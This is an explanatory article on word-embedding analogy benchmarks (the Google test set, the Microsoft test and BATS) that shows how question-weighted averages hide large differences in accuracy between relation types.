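# Word-embedding analogy tests: how accuracy differs by type of relation and what the average score hides

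## Word vectors, analogy questions and two ways to average

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that stands for a word. A program learns the numbers from the words that appear nearby in a large body of text (a corpus), and words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and co-workers at Google published word2vec, a fast way of learning such vectors. They also showed that simple arithmetic on the vectors was often enough to answer questions like "man is to king as woman is to what?". Analogy questions soon became a standard test of embeddings. Researchers posed thousands of them, counted the correct answers and usually reported a single percentage.

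That percentage combines results from very different relations. With the same vectors, accuracy may be high for going from a singular noun to its plural, or from a country to its capital, but low for going from a whole to one of its parts.

### Learning vectors from neighbouring words

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) described two training procedures in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. In the sentence "the farmer milked the cow before dawn", continuous bag-of-words (CBOW) predicts "cow" from the average of the vectors of the surrounding words (milked, the, before, dawn). It is called a "bag" because averaging discards word order. Skip-gram does the reverse, predicting each of the surrounding words from the vector for "cow". CBOW performed best with four context words on either side. Skip-gram used a window of up to ten words on either side, but the program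 drew the width at random at each position so that distant words counted for less.

For a corpus of T words w₁, …, w_T and a window of c words on each side, CBOW maximises

(1/T) Σₜ log p(wₜ | wₜ₋c, …, wₜ₋₁, wₜ₊₁, …, wₜ₊c)

and skip-gram maximises

(1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ log p(wₜ₊ⱼ | wₜ), with j running from −c to c and skipping 0.

The probabilities come from dot products (multiply two vectors entry by entry and add up the results). In skip-gram each word i has a vector vᵢ for its role as the given word and another, uᵢ, for its role as a neighbour, and

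p(j | i) = exp(vᵢ · uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(vᵢ · uₖ),

where k runs over the whole vocabulary. Training adjusts the numbers little by little so that the words that really occur near i get higher probabilities. "Cow" and "goat" have many neighbours in common, so they need to yield similar predictions, and their vectors drift towards each other.

The sum over the vocabulary is slow to compute when there are a million words. Mikolov and his co-workers first avoided computing it in full by arranging the vocabulary in a binary tree. Their follow-up paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), introduced a simpler alternative, negative sampling, in which the model only has to distinguish a true neighbour from a few words drawn at random.

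GloVe (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) starts from a table of how often each word occurs near each other word in the whole corpus, whereas word2vec works through the text one window at a time. GloVe then uses weighted least squares to fit the vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, is close to the logarithm of the pair's count in that table.

Neither method trains on analogies, as Peterson, Chen and Griffiths point out in *Parallelograms revisited* (2020). Anything the vectors capture about plurals or capitals is a by-product of predicting or counting neighbouring words, and there is no obvious reason to expect that process to capture every relation equally well.

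### Cosine similarity and the offset method

The usual measure of how alike two word vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The lengths of the vectors make no difference to it.

The offset of a word pair a : b is the difference b − a, taken to represent the relation between the two words. To answer a : b :: c : ?, the offset method adds that difference to c and looks for the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result:

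answer = argmax cos(d, b − a + c), over all words d in the vocabulary except a, b and c.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, named this method 3CosAdd. The practice of excluding the three question words goes back to Mikolov's group, and it affects the scores more than its brief mention suggests.

A small example uses two numbers per word: man (1, 1), woman (1, 3), king (4, 1) and queen (4, 3). The first number could be read as royalty and the second as gender, although the hundreds of numbers in a real embedding have no such labels. For man : woman :: king : ?, the offset is woman − man = (0, 2). Adding it to king gives (4, 3), which is the vector for queen, so the cosine between the result and queen is 1. The offset from king to queen is also (0, 2), so the four words form a parallelogram (here a rectangle).

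Man has the second-highest cosine at 0.99, ahead of king at 0.92 and woman at 0.82. Man is the farthest of the three from (4, 3) in ordinary distance, but it lies in nearly the same direction, and cosine depends only on direction. The exclusion rule leaves queen as the only possible answer in this four-word vocabulary. A real search is much harder, because Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words and b − a + c will rarely coincide with the vector for any of them.

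In the word2vec experiments all the vectors had been rescaled to length 1. Levy and Goldberg showed that under this condition the offset method picks the word d that maximises

cos(d, b) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, c).

The dot product of d with b − a + c splits into three dot products, which are cosines when the vectors have length 1. The remaining divisor, the length of b − a + c, is the same for every candidate. The method therefore favors words that are similar to woman and king but not to man. It can go wrong because one large similarity can outweigh the other two. In Levy and Goldberg's example, London : England :: Baghdad : ?, their word2vec vectors gave the answer Mosul. Iraq is more similar to England than Mosul is (0.153 against 0.130), but Mosul is more similar to Baghdad than Iraq is (0.755 against 0.631), and the second gap is several times the size of the first.

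An answer normally counts as correct only if it is the exact word the test's makers chose. Given big : bigger :: small : ?, one of the Google group's models answered "larger" instead of "smaller". "Larger" is also a comparative about size, but it scores zero, as would a good synonym of the expected word. Accuracy here is the share of questions with an exact match.

### The parallelogram model of 1973

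Psychologists had used the same geometry forty years earlier. In *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) proposed that people store concepts as points in a space and judge a : b :: c : d to be a good analogy when the offset from a to b matches the offset from c to d in both length and direction. This parallelogram model treats relational similarity, meaning how alike the relations in two pairs are, as the similarity of their offsets. For an incomplete analogy, the model defines an ideal point, c + b − a, and predicts that people will favour the available answer nearest to it.

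To test this, they used a space from Nancy Henley, who had asked people to rate how different 30 mammals were from one another. A scaling program had turned the ratings into positions in three dimensions, roughly size, ferocity and humanness. In the first experiment, 35 students ranked four possible answers to each of 30 problems, such as rat : pig :: goat : ?. The students ranked the animal nearest the ideal point first about 71 per cent of the time, and the farthest first less than 5 per cent of the time. Guessing would have given 25 per cent for each.

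The second experiment was a stricter test. If only the ideal point matters, two questions with the same ideal point and the same four options should draw the same spread of answers. With 44 students and twelve such pairs of questions, the spreads differed by more than chance would explain (a chi-squared total of 109.7 on 60 degrees of freedom). Rumelhart and Abrahamson noted that a few comparisons caused most of the excess, and that without the two worst the total fell to 84.0 on 54. They concluded that the prediction held to a first approximation. That seems fair, though 84.0 is still above the conventional 5 per cent threshold of about 72, and dropping the two worst comparisons after seeing the results favours the prediction.

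In a third experiment, they taught 25 people three invented animals, the bof, the dax and the zuk, using only analogies with real ones. The learners then rated how much each invented animal differed from the 30 mammals. Their average ratings correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with the distances in Henley's space, so the analogies had placed the new concepts close to where the model predicted.

This is good evidence for the parallelogram in one compact domain, but the task differed somewhat from the one later used to test word2vec. The students chose among four animals instead of a whole vocabulary, and the model measured closeness by straight-line distance instead of angle. More importantly here, the experimenters drew the animals in the first experiment at random, and the step from rat to pig is some mixture of size, ferocity and humanness that has no name in English. The experiments therefore did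 not show whether a named relation, such as plural or capital city, corresponds to a roughly constant step from one word pair to the next. The model then attracted little attention for decades. Peterson and colleagues mention one exception, a 1993 study by Sadler and Shoben on names of occupations, in which a nearest-neighbour rule fitted people's choices better than the parallelogram did.

### Kinds of relation

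*Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) sorts relations into four types. An inflectional relation is a grammatical change of form, as in student : students. A derivational relation links a word to another built from it, as in argue : argument. Lexicographic relations are the ones a dictionary or thesaurus records, such as synonym, antonym, kind of and part of (car : engine). Encyclopedic relations are facts about the world, such as Athens : Greece. Causal relations, such as virus : illness, are a fifth type, not included in the paper's forty categories.

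Many papers use a coarser division into "syntactic" and "semantic" questions, but the meaning of these labels depends on the test. A figure for "semantic accuracy" therefore means little unless the reader knows which relations it covers. In the Google test set, which Mikolov's group published along with word2vec, the syntactic questions include inflections (walking : walked), derivations (apparent : apparently) and pairs such as Switzerland : Swiss, which might equally be classed as geography. The semantic questions cover capitals, currencies, American cities and gendered pairs such as brother : sister. They leave out synonyms and part-whole relations, both of which Gladkova and her co-authors include in their semantic questions. Researchers can also divide the same test differently. Mikolov's group described the Google set as having five semantic and nine syntactic categories, while Levy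 and Goldberg described the same fourteen as seven semantic and seven syntactic.

### Two averages

Suppose a test has K categories, one for each relation. Category k has nₖ questions. If the vectors give the correct answer to cₖ of them, the category's accuracy is aₖ = cₖ / nₖ. There are two common ways to average these accuracies.

Question-weighted average = (c₁ + … + c_K) / (n₁ + … + n_K)

Category-weighted average = (a₁ + … + a_K) / K

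The machine-learning literature often calls these the micro-average and the macro-average. The micro-average counts every question equally, so categories with more questions affect the result more. The macro-average is the mean of the category accuracies, so each category counts equally, however few questions it has.

With an invented test of two categories the gap is easy to see. Let the first have 900 questions and an accuracy of 90 per cent, and the second 100 questions and an accuracy of 10 per cent. The question-weighted average is 820 / 1,000, or 82 per cent, and the category-weighted average is 50 per cent. In general

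question-weighted − category-weighted = cov(n, a) / n̄,

where cov(n, a) is the covariance across categories between size and accuracy (dividing by K), and n̄ is the mean category size. The question-weighted figure is the higher one whenever the larger categories tend to be the easier ones. When all the categories are the same size the two averages are identical.

A category's size often reflects how it was built. Each question in the Google set joins two word pairs from the same manually written list, and a list of 68 American cities and their states yielded about 2,500 questions. A list of m pairs gives up to m(m − 1) questions, since each pair can serve as the example for every other. Doubling the list therefore roughly quadruples the category's weight in a question-weighted average, whether or not the relation is of special interest.

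Category weighting removes that distortion, but a high average by itself still tells a reader very little about accuracy on any one relation. A category with a share w of the total weight can have an accuracy of zero while the average is as high as 1 − w, which is 97.5 per cent in a test of forty equally weighted categories. To infer more, a reader needs evidence that accuracy on one relation correlates with accuracy on others.

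## The Google test set of 2013

The Google test set became the standard analogy test for word embeddings. It has 19,544 questions in 14 categories. Mikolov and colleagues classed 8,869 of the questions as semantic and 10,675 as syntactic.

### How the Google group built the questions

Each question joins two word pairs from one of the lists the group made by hand, as in "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?" The lists contain only single words, so New York is missing from the American cities. The counts below come from *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016).

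| Category | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Semantic** | | **8,869** |
| Common capitals | Athens : Greece | 506 |
| All capitals | Astana : Kazakhstan | 4,524 |
| US cities and states | Chicago : Illinois | 2,467 |
| Currencies | Angola : kwanza | 866 |
| Gender | brother : sister | 506 |
| **Syntactic** | | **10,675** |
| Nationality adjectives | Switzerland : Swiss | 1,599 |
| Past tense | walking : walked | 1,560 |
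| Comparatives | great : greater | 1,332 |
| Plural nouns | dollar : dollars | 1,332 |
| Superlatives | easy : easiest | 1,122 |
| Present participles | think : thinking | 1,056 |
| Adjective to adverb | apparent : apparently | 992 |
| "Plural verbs" | work : works | 870 |
| Opposites | ethical : unethical | 812 |

Some of the labels are misleading. The "plural verbs" category contains singular forms such as "works". The opposites differ only by a prefix, so they do not test antonyms such as clean : dirty. The capital questions supply the city and require the country, although people often describe them as "country to capital".

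The group thought 100 per cent accuracy was probably impossible under the exact-match rule, because their models had no information about how words are built. Word2vec treats "walk" and "walked" as two separate items in the vocabulary.

Mikolov and colleagues also printed a small model's answers for ten relations, seven of them absent from the test. Given copper : Cu, the model correctly produced Zn for zinc and Au for gold, but it produced "plutonium" for uranium. Given Microsoft : Ballmer, it produced "Yahoo" for Google. Mikolov and colleagues estimated that these examples would score about 60 per cent under exact matching.

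### The first results

The largest models were trained on six billion words of Google News and represented each word with 1,000 numbers. The table compares them with smaller models and two older designs, a feed-forward network and a recurrent network, which both predict each word from the words before it. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Numbers per word | Training words | Semantic | Syntactic | Total |
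|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram, large | 1,000 | 6 billion | 66.1 | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| CBOW, large | 1,000 | 6 billion | 57.3 | 68.9 | 63.7 |
| Skip-gram, small | 300 | 783 million | 50.0 | 55.9 | 53.3 |
| Feed-forward network | 100 | 6 billion | 34.2 | 64.5 | 50.8 |
| CBOW, small | 300 | 783 million | 15.5 | 53.1 | 36.1 |
| Recurrent network | 640 | 320 million | 8.6 | 36.5 | 24.6 |

The total scores of the two large models differ by only 1.9 points. Skip-gram is 8.8 points ahead on the semantic questions and 3.8 behind on the syntactic ones, so the differences partly cancel. The total scores of the small skip-gram model and the feed-forward network differ by 2.5 points, but their semantic scores differ by almost 16. Linzen later found that three sets of skip-gram vectors that differed only in their context windows had similar averages but different category scores.

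The small CBOW model answered more than half of the syntactic questions correctly but fewer than one in six of the semantic ones, a difference that its total of 36.1% does not show. The large CBOW model scored 42 points higher than the small one on the semantic questions and 16 points higher on the syntactic ones. Doubling only the training text or only the vector length had made little difference to CBOW. With one pass through the data, its semantic score rose from 13.8% to 16.1% with twice the text and to 15.4% with vectors twice as long. The large models also used a different training set-up, so the comparison between small and large models does not isolate the effect of scale.

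The best skip-gram model scored one point higher on the semantic questions than on the syntactic ones. Later vectors often had a larger semantic lead. In *Uncovering divergent linguistic information in word embeddings*, Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues (2018) tested three widely used sets of ready-made vectors, keeping the 200,000 most frequent words in each. The semantic and syntactic scores were 76.5 and 74.9 for word2vec, 83.2 and 76.2 for GloVe, and 89.8 and 82.4 for fastText, an extension of skip-gram that also uses the letter sequences inside words.

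Whether vectors score higher on the semantic questions than on the syntactic ones depends on how they were trained. In *Evaluating Word Embedding Models* (2019), fastText vectors trained on a 2010 copy of Wikipedia scored 19.1 on the semantic questions and 58.3 on the syntactic ones, while skip-gram vectors trained on the same text scored 77.6 and 67.1. The ready-made fastText vectors were trained on 600 billion words and symbols of web text.

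### What the semantic questions cover

The two capital categories supply 5,030 of the 8,869 semantic questions, or 56.7 per cent. American cities add 2,467 (27.8 per cent), currencies 866 (9.8 per cent) and gendered pairs 506 (5.7 per cent). Matching a city to its country or state therefore makes up about 85 per cent of the weight in the semantic score, and all but the gendered pairs involve geography in some way.

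None of the questions concerns cause and effect, and the semantic part also lacks synonyms and part-whole relations. A model with no usable information about any of these could still score 100 per cent. The large skip-gram model's score of 66.1 per cent is thus good evidence that it had learned a lot about places, but very weak evidence about meaning in general. The choice of relations greatly affects accuracy. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, cite GloVe scores of 80.4 per cent on the Google set and 28.5 per cent on BATS, a later test with forty equally sized categories.

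Country names also appear in the syntactic questions about nationality adjectives. Together, the capital, currency and nationality categories make up 7,495 questions, or 38 per cent of the test. A corpus that covers international news well, as Google News presumably does, helps with all of these categories.

### The companion test from Microsoft

The Google group also reported scores on a slightly older test that deals only with grammatical form. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) introduced it in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*. They took 100 frequent words from each of four classes: comparative adjectives, plural nouns, possessive nouns and base forms of verbs. They matched each word at random with five others from its class and wrote the questions in both directions, so that see : saw :: return : ? has a counterpart in saw : see :: returned : ?. This gave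 1,000 questions for each of eight patterns, three for adjectives, two for nouns and three for verbs.

Their best vectors, which combined several recurrent networks, answered 39.6 per cent of the 8,000 questions correctly. Accuracy was 62.2 per cent on verbs, 29.2 on nouns and 23.9 on adjectives. Each pattern had the same number of questions, so no oversized category skewed the average, but every part of speech still differed from it by more than ten points. The average does not include semantic relations, which the same researchers studied separately by ranking word pairs from an existing dataset.

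The Microsoft and Google tests could lead to different choices of model. The Google group trained CBOW and skip-gram on the same 320 million words, representing each word with 640 numbers. CBOW scored higher on the Microsoft test (61% to 56%) and on the Google syntactic questions (64% to 59%), but skip-gram scored higher on the Google semantic questions (55% to 24%).

### Accuracy by category

Levy and Goldberg published a score for each of the 14 categories. They compared skip-gram vectors of 600 numbers with vectors they called explicit, which are much longer and mostly zeros. Each entry in an explicit vector stands for one neighbouring word in one position, such as "majesty" immediately before the target word. Its value is the logarithm of how much more often the two words occur together than chance would predict, or zero if that logarithm is negative. Levy and Goldberg found the answers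 with a variant of the offset method that multiplies and divides the three cosines instead of adding and subtracting them.

| Category | Skip-gram (%) | Explicit vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Common capitals | 90.51 | 99.41 |
| Nationality adjectives | 89.37 | 90.56 |
| Comparatives | 86.11 | 77.85 |
| All capitals | 77.61 | 92.73 |
| Gender | 76.48 | 60.08 |
| Plural nouns | 72.15 | 76.05 |
| "Plural verbs" | 71.15 | 55.75 |
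| Past tense | 65.83 | 48.85 |
| Present participles | 63.35 | 65.06 |
| US cities and states | 56.95 | 64.69 |
| Superlatives | 56.72 | 63.45 |
| Opposites | 37.07 | 28.94 |
| Adjective to adverb | 24.29 | 14.01 |
| Currencies | 14.55 | 10.53 |

ACL Wiki's *Google analogy test set (State of the art)* lists accuracy by relation, which ranges from 10.53 to 99.41 per cent for the explicit vectors and from 14.55 to 90.51 per cent for skip-gram.

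Most of the variation in accuracy lies within the semantic and syntactic categories. Currencies and capitals are both semantic relations that require facts about countries, yet their scores are at opposite ends of the table. Among the syntactic relations, skip-gram scores 86 per cent on comparatives and 24 per cent on adverbs. The Google group's separate semantic and syntactic scores are an improvement on a single total, but they still hide most of this variation.

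In these figures, which kind of vector scores higher depends on how the categories are weighted. Over all the questions, the explicit vectors beat skip-gram by 68.24 per cent to 66.72. When each of the 14 categories has equal weight, skip-gram leads by 63.0 per cent to 60.6. The order changes because of the "all capitals" category, which holds 23 per cent of the questions but is only one of the 14 categories. The explicit vectors answer roughly 680 more questions correctly than skip-gram in that category, more than twice their lead over the whole test.

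### Question-weighted and category-weighted scores

Drozd and colleagues calculated both averages for vectors they had trained on about five billion words. With the offset method, skip-gram had a question-weighted average of 75.1 per cent and a category-weighted average of 66.6. GloVe scored 79.6 and 67.8. Vectors of 1,000 numbers made by singular value decomposition, a way of compressing a table of word co-occurrences, scored 58.1 and 49.4. The question-weighted average was higher each time, which Drozd and colleagues attributed to the large and relatively easy capital categories. GloVe's lead over skip-gram shrinks from 4.5 points to 1.2 under category weighting.

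The reported standard deviation between categories was 23 percentage points for skip-gram, 26 for GloVe and 25 for the compressed vectors. For skip-gram, a category one standard deviation below the mean would have an accuracy of about 44 per cent, and a category one above it about 90 per cent.

An example with invented accuracies and the real question counts shows how the semantic score behaves. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of the questions in both capital categories, 60 per cent of those on American cities, 15 per cent on currencies and 80 per cent on gender. Its question-weighted average is

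(0.90 × 5,030 + 0.60 × 2,467 + 0.15 × 866 + 0.80 × 506) / 8,869 = 73.8 per cent

and its category-weighted average is

(90 + 90 + 60 + 15 + 80) / 5 = 67.0 per cent.

A sixth category, on cause and effect, would add 50 × 49 = 2,450 questions from 50 word pairs. If the model answered 5 per cent of them correctly, the question-weighted average would fall to 58.9 per cent and the category-weighted average to 56.7 per cent, even though the vectors had not changed.

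How far the question-weighted average falls depends on how many causal pairs the test's makers happened to write. With 23 pairs instead of 50, there would be 506 causal questions, and the average would fall only to about 70 per cent. The category-weighted average would be 56.7 per cent either way.

But category weighting also depends on arbitrary choices. "Common capitals" and "all capitals" test the same relation, so a researcher could reasonably treat them as one category. In the example without causal questions, merging them would lower the category-weighted average from 67.0 to about 61 per cent, because the easiest relation would no longer count twice.

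### How 23 word pairs become 506 questions

The large number of questions makes the scores look more precise than they are. Combining each of 23 word pairs with every other would give 23 × 22 = 506 questions, the number in both the common capitals and gender categories. Ten of the 14 categories have a question count that fits this pattern. The 1,332 questions on plural nouns, for example, would need only 37 pairs.

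Questions built this way are not independent of one another. With 23 pairs, each country is the correct answer to 22 questions and part of the worked example in another 22. A poor vector for one country can therefore affect 44 of the 506 questions, or nearly 9 per cent of the category.

At an accuracy of 80 per cent, 506 independent questions would give a 95 per cent margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. If success depended entirely on which country was the answer, there would in effect be only 23 observations, and the margin would be about 16 points. The right figure depends on how strongly results for the same word are correlated. Resampling whole word pairs instead of single questions would give a more realistic margin.

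Levy and Goldberg's error analysis suggests that mistakes cluster. In the city-to-state category, their skip-gram vectors gave the wrong answer "Fresno" 82 times, so a single badly placed word can evidently cause dozens of errors. They counted an error as a "default" error if the same wrong answer came up ten or more times within a relation. On the Google and Microsoft tests together, such errors made up 39 per cent of all mistakes with skip-gram and 49 per cent with the explicit vectors.

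### The case for a single score

Mikolov and colleagues had good reason to want a numerical score for word vectors. Earlier papers typically compared sets of vectors by printing a few words with their nearest neighbours and leaving readers to judge. Such a list can easily show that France is close to Italy, but it gives little help in choosing between two models that both place them close together.

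The group used the test set to compare vector lengths and amounts of training text, which would have been hard to do with a table of nearest neighbours. They first trained CBOW models on samples of the news text and tested them on questions limited to the 30,000 most frequent words. Accuracy rose from 13.4 per cent, with vectors of 50 numbers per word and 24 million words of text, to 50.4 per cent, with 600 numbers and 783 million words. Increasing only one of the two brought smaller and smaller gains, so the group concluded that vector length and the amount of text should grow together.

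Mikolov and his colleagues believed that vectors with higher scores would be more useful "for certain applications". They suggested machine translation, information retrieval and question answering, but they did not test this in the paper.

"Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space" included one result that might have prompted caution about the analogy scores. The Microsoft Sentence Completion Challenge consists of 1,040 sentences, each with a missing word and five options. Skip-gram alone scored 48.0 per cent, whereas recurrent networks had reached 55.4, even though their vectors had done far worse on the analogy questions. Combining the two raised the score to 58.9, a record at the time. This is indirect evidence at best, because the challenge tests a whole model's predictions and not only its word vectors.

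### Analogy scores and performance in applications

Later researchers tested the belief by giving different sets of vectors to the same application and comparing the results with the analogy scores. Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings*, did this with six kinds of vectors, each with 50 numbers per word. CBOW scored highest on analogies, with 52.2 per cent, while vectors from an earlier neural network by Collobert and Weston scored only 10.9 per cent.

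For chunking, which here meant marking noun phrases, that order reversed. The Collobert and Weston vectors led with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 94.12, against 93.93 for CBOW. The difference was statistically significant but tiny. All six kinds of vectors scored within 0.22 points of one another, and differences that small are hard for any test to predict.

When Schnabel and colleagues used the vectors to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the differences were larger and the ranking almost matched the one for analogies. CBOW again came first, at 75.8, and only two neighbouring methods swapped places. But a classifier that used plain word counts scored 88.9, higher than any of the embeddings.

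*Evaluating Word Embedding Models* compared sixteen sets of vectors and found that analogy accuracy correlated most strongly with performance in sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is favourable. Neither analogies nor any other direct test of the vectors correlated highly with performance in part-of-speech tagging, chunking or name recognition. The Google semantic questions predicted performance better than the syntactic ones, despite their narrow subject matter. Eight of the sixteen sets were adjusted versions of the other eight, so the correlations rest on less evidence than sixteen independent sets would provide.

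Rogers, Hosur Ananthakrishna and Rumshisky (2018), in *What's in Your Embedding, And How It Predicts Task Performance*, had more to work with: 60 sets of vectors and eight applications. Analogy scores again had little correlation with tagging, chunking and name recognition. They did correlate with the other five applications:

- classifying the relation between two nouns
- judging the sentiment of single sentences
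- judging the sentiment of whole reviews
- separating subjective from objective sentences
- deciding whether one sentence follows from another

Rogers and colleagues took their analogy questions from BATS and found the answers by a different method, so their result does not transfer directly to the Google score. It does help explain why earlier studies were so discouraging. They point out that two of those studies used nine or fewer sets of vectors and concentrated on labelling tasks. One of the two, *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance* (Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo, 2016), examined word-similarity tests, not analogies.

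The belief of 2013 was therefore partly right. Analogy scores give some indication of how well embeddings will work in applications that depend on what words mean, but very little indication of how well they will work for labelling the words in a sentence.

Artetxe and colleagues identified one reason for the loose connection: an analogy score can change without any change in the information that the vectors contain. Put the vectors in a matrix X with one row per word, and factor XᵀX as QΛQᵀ, where the columns of Q are perpendicular directions and the diagonal matrix Λ holds a positive number for each of them. The adjusted vectors are

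X′ = XQΛ^α.

With α = 0, the adjustment only rotates the space, so every similarity stays the same. A positive α gives more weight to the directions in which the vectors already extend furthest, and a negative α gives them less. At α = 0.5, two words count as similar when they have similar patterns of similarity to the rest of the vocabulary. The adjustment is reversible, so it neither adds nor removes information.

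Within limits, lowering α tended to improve results on the semantic questions at the expense of the syntactic ones, and raising it did the reverse. With α = −0.65, the semantic score of the ready-made word2vec vectors rose from 76.5 to 81.0 per cent. Their best syntactic score, 75.0 per cent, came at α = 0.10.

Artetxe and colleagues then used the adjusted vectors to judge how similar two sentences were in meaning. One method averaged the word vectors in each sentence and took the cosine between the averages. With GloVe vectors and α = 0.5, its correlation with human ratings, on a scale of 100, fell by 18.2 points. A neural network trained for the task lost only 3.7 points. Such a network first applies its own linear transformation to the vectors, and it can learn one that undoes much of the adjustment. The offset method has no such step, so its score depends heavily on how the vectors are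 arranged.

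## BATS, a test with forty equally sized categories

The Google set contains little word-building and no synonyms or part-whole relations, so a high score on it doesn't show how well the offset method handles them. In 2016 Gladkova and colleagues published a broader test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has forty categories, ten for each of four types of relation: inflectional, derivational, lexicographic and encyclopedic. All the categories are the same size, so the two kinds of average are equal.

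### The design of BATS

Each category has 50 word pairs. The paper reports 99,200 questions in total, or 2,480 per category. Matching each pair with every other pair in its category gives 50 × 49 = 2,450 questions per category and 98,000 in total, but the difference is too small to matter.

In the Google set, walk : walks could be a verb with its third-person form or a noun with its plural, and each word has only one vector for both uses. To reduce such ambiguity in the inflectional and derivational categories, Gladkova and her co-authors dropped every word that WordNet, a large electronic dictionary, lists under more than one part of speech. From the remaining pairs, they took the 50 most frequent in their corpus.

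They did not apply this filter to the other twenty categories, because common words often have several uses. WordNet lists even "dog" and "cat" as verbs. A list of animals without such words would consist mostly of rarities like "aardvark", and rare words lower the scores for a different reason. They removed only clear cases. For example, they dropped the prophet Muhammad from the list of people and their occupations because many people share the name.

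BATS also accepts several correct answers where they make sense, so it is more lenient than the Google set in this respect. If the question asks what kind of thing a dog is, both "mammal" and "canine" count. The alternatives come from WordNet.

### From 80.4 to 28.5 per cent

The GloVe vectors that scored 80.4 per cent on the Google set and only 28.5 per cent on BATS were trained on about five billion words of Wikipedia and web text. Their Google score was higher than the 71.7 per cent reported in the original GloVe paper, so the low BATS score was not due to poor vectors. Count-based vectors, which Gladkova and colleagues compressed with singular value decomposition (SVD), scored at most 22.1 per cent on BATS.

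Part of the drop comes from the equal weighting. The two capital categories make up 26 per cent of the Google questions, but capitals are only one of the forty categories in BATS. A second GloVe model, from Drozd and colleagues, gives a rough estimate of the effect. Weighting the Google categories equally lowered its score by about 12 points, to 67.8 per cent, while its BATS average was 28.1 per cent. The remaining gap of about 40 points comes from the choice of relations and word pairs.

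### Word-building is nearly as hard as dictionary relations

Drozd and colleagues also reported offset-method accuracy for each type of relation, in per cent:

| Type of relation | Skip-gram | GloVe | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 61.0 | 59.9 | 44.0 |
| Encyclopedic | 26.5 | 31.5 | 18.5 |
| Derivational | 11.2 | 10.2 | 9.8 |
| Lexicographic | 9.1 | 10.9 | 10.1 |

The low derivational scores surprised Gladkova and her co-authors. Derivation, like inflection, changes a word's form, adding a prefix in able : unable and a suffix in usual : usually. Yet its scores are close to those for synonyms, antonyms and part-whole relations, and slightly lower with GloVe and SVD.

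The common summary that syntactic relations are easy and semantic ones hard is therefore too coarse. Skip-gram averages 36.1 per cent on the relations of form (inflection and derivation) and 17.8 per cent on the relations of meaning, which fits that summary. But its scores on inflection and derivation are both far from 36.1, and it scores 15 points higher on encyclopedic relations, which are relations of meaning, than on derivation.

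The Google results showed signs of this. Among the syntactic categories, Levy and Goldberg's skip-gram vectors scored lowest on adverbs and on opposites formed with a prefix. Together these two categories supply only 17 per cent of the syntactic questions, so they had little effect on the syntactic score.

Vectors may contain the relevant information even when the offset score is low. With LRCos, a method that learns from many example pairs, skip-gram's accuracy on derivational relations rose to 45.6 per cent.

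### The spread within each type

Gladkova and colleagues published the scores of their SVD vectors for every category. The table gives the results for their best SVD model, which used a window of three words and vectors of 1,000 numbers. Each column lists the categories from easiest to hardest, with an example pair and the accuracy in per cent.

| Inflectional | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic | Derivational |
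|---|---|---|---|
| student : students, 71 | Athens : Greece, 77 | up : down, 33 | create : recreate, 24 |
| follow : following, 71 | Bolivia : Spanish, 28 | clean : dirty, 19 | usual : usually, 18 |
| strong : stronger, 61 | actor : actress, 25 | sofa : couch, 16 | able : unable, 13 |
| strong : strongest, 57 | York : Yorkshire, 18 | cry : scream, 12 | same : sameness, 13 |
| wife : wives, 50 | blood : red, 18 | cat : feline, 10 | argue : argument, 12 |
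| follow : follows, 37 | Lincoln : president, 15 | bag : pouch, 8 | continue : continuation, 10 |
| follow : followed, 32 | Lincoln : American, 10 | sea : water, 5 | used : overused, 8 |
| following : followed, 30 | dog : bark, 3 | plum : fruit, 4 | allow : allowable, 4 |
| follows : followed, 25 | cat : kitten, 2 | car : engine, 3 | provide : provider, 2 |
| following : follows, 20 | fox : den, 0 | player : team, 0 | life : lifeless, 0 |

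Only 14 of the 40 categories score above the overall average of 22.1 per cent, and nine score below 5. The encyclopedic categories average about 20 per cent, but only 13 without capitals. Accuracy was 77 per cent on questions about capitals and essentially zero on questions about where animals live, although both test facts about the world.

Accuracy also varies within inflection. Six of the inflection categories each pair two of the same four verb forms (follow, follows, following and followed), and their scores range from 20 to 71 per cent. Binary antonyms such as up : down, a dictionary relation, score higher than four of these six.

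The BATS average still depends on which relations it includes. Skip-gram averages 27 per cent over the four types, but would average 44 per cent without the derivational and lexicographic categories.

### Window size and vector length

Training settings might explain some of these differences if different relations need different settings. Gladkova and colleagues tested context windows of two to eight words with the SVD vectors, and 39 of the 40 categories reached their best score, or tied for it, with a window of two, three or four. They did not find that wide windows suit relations of meaning and narrow ones suit grammar, as researchers had often assumed.

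Within that narrow range, however, scores for individual categories moved in different directions. Widening the window from two words to four raised accuracy on capitals from 69 to 79 per cent and on pairs such as follow : followed from 26 to 36 per cent. It lowered accuracy on exact synonyms such as sofa : couch from 19 to 13 per cent, and on the nationalities of famous people from 19 to 3 per cent.

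Vector length had equally mixed effects. The researchers kept the window at five words and varied the length from 100 to 1,200 numbers. Accuracy in nineteen categories peaked at 1,200 or had not begun to decline by then. Fourteen categories peaked somewhere between 200 and 1,100, two got worse as the vectors grew, and the other five showed no effect or an erratic one. The type of relation did not predict the pattern. For example, superlatives such as strong : strongest were among the nineteen, but comparatives such as strong : stronger peaked earlier.

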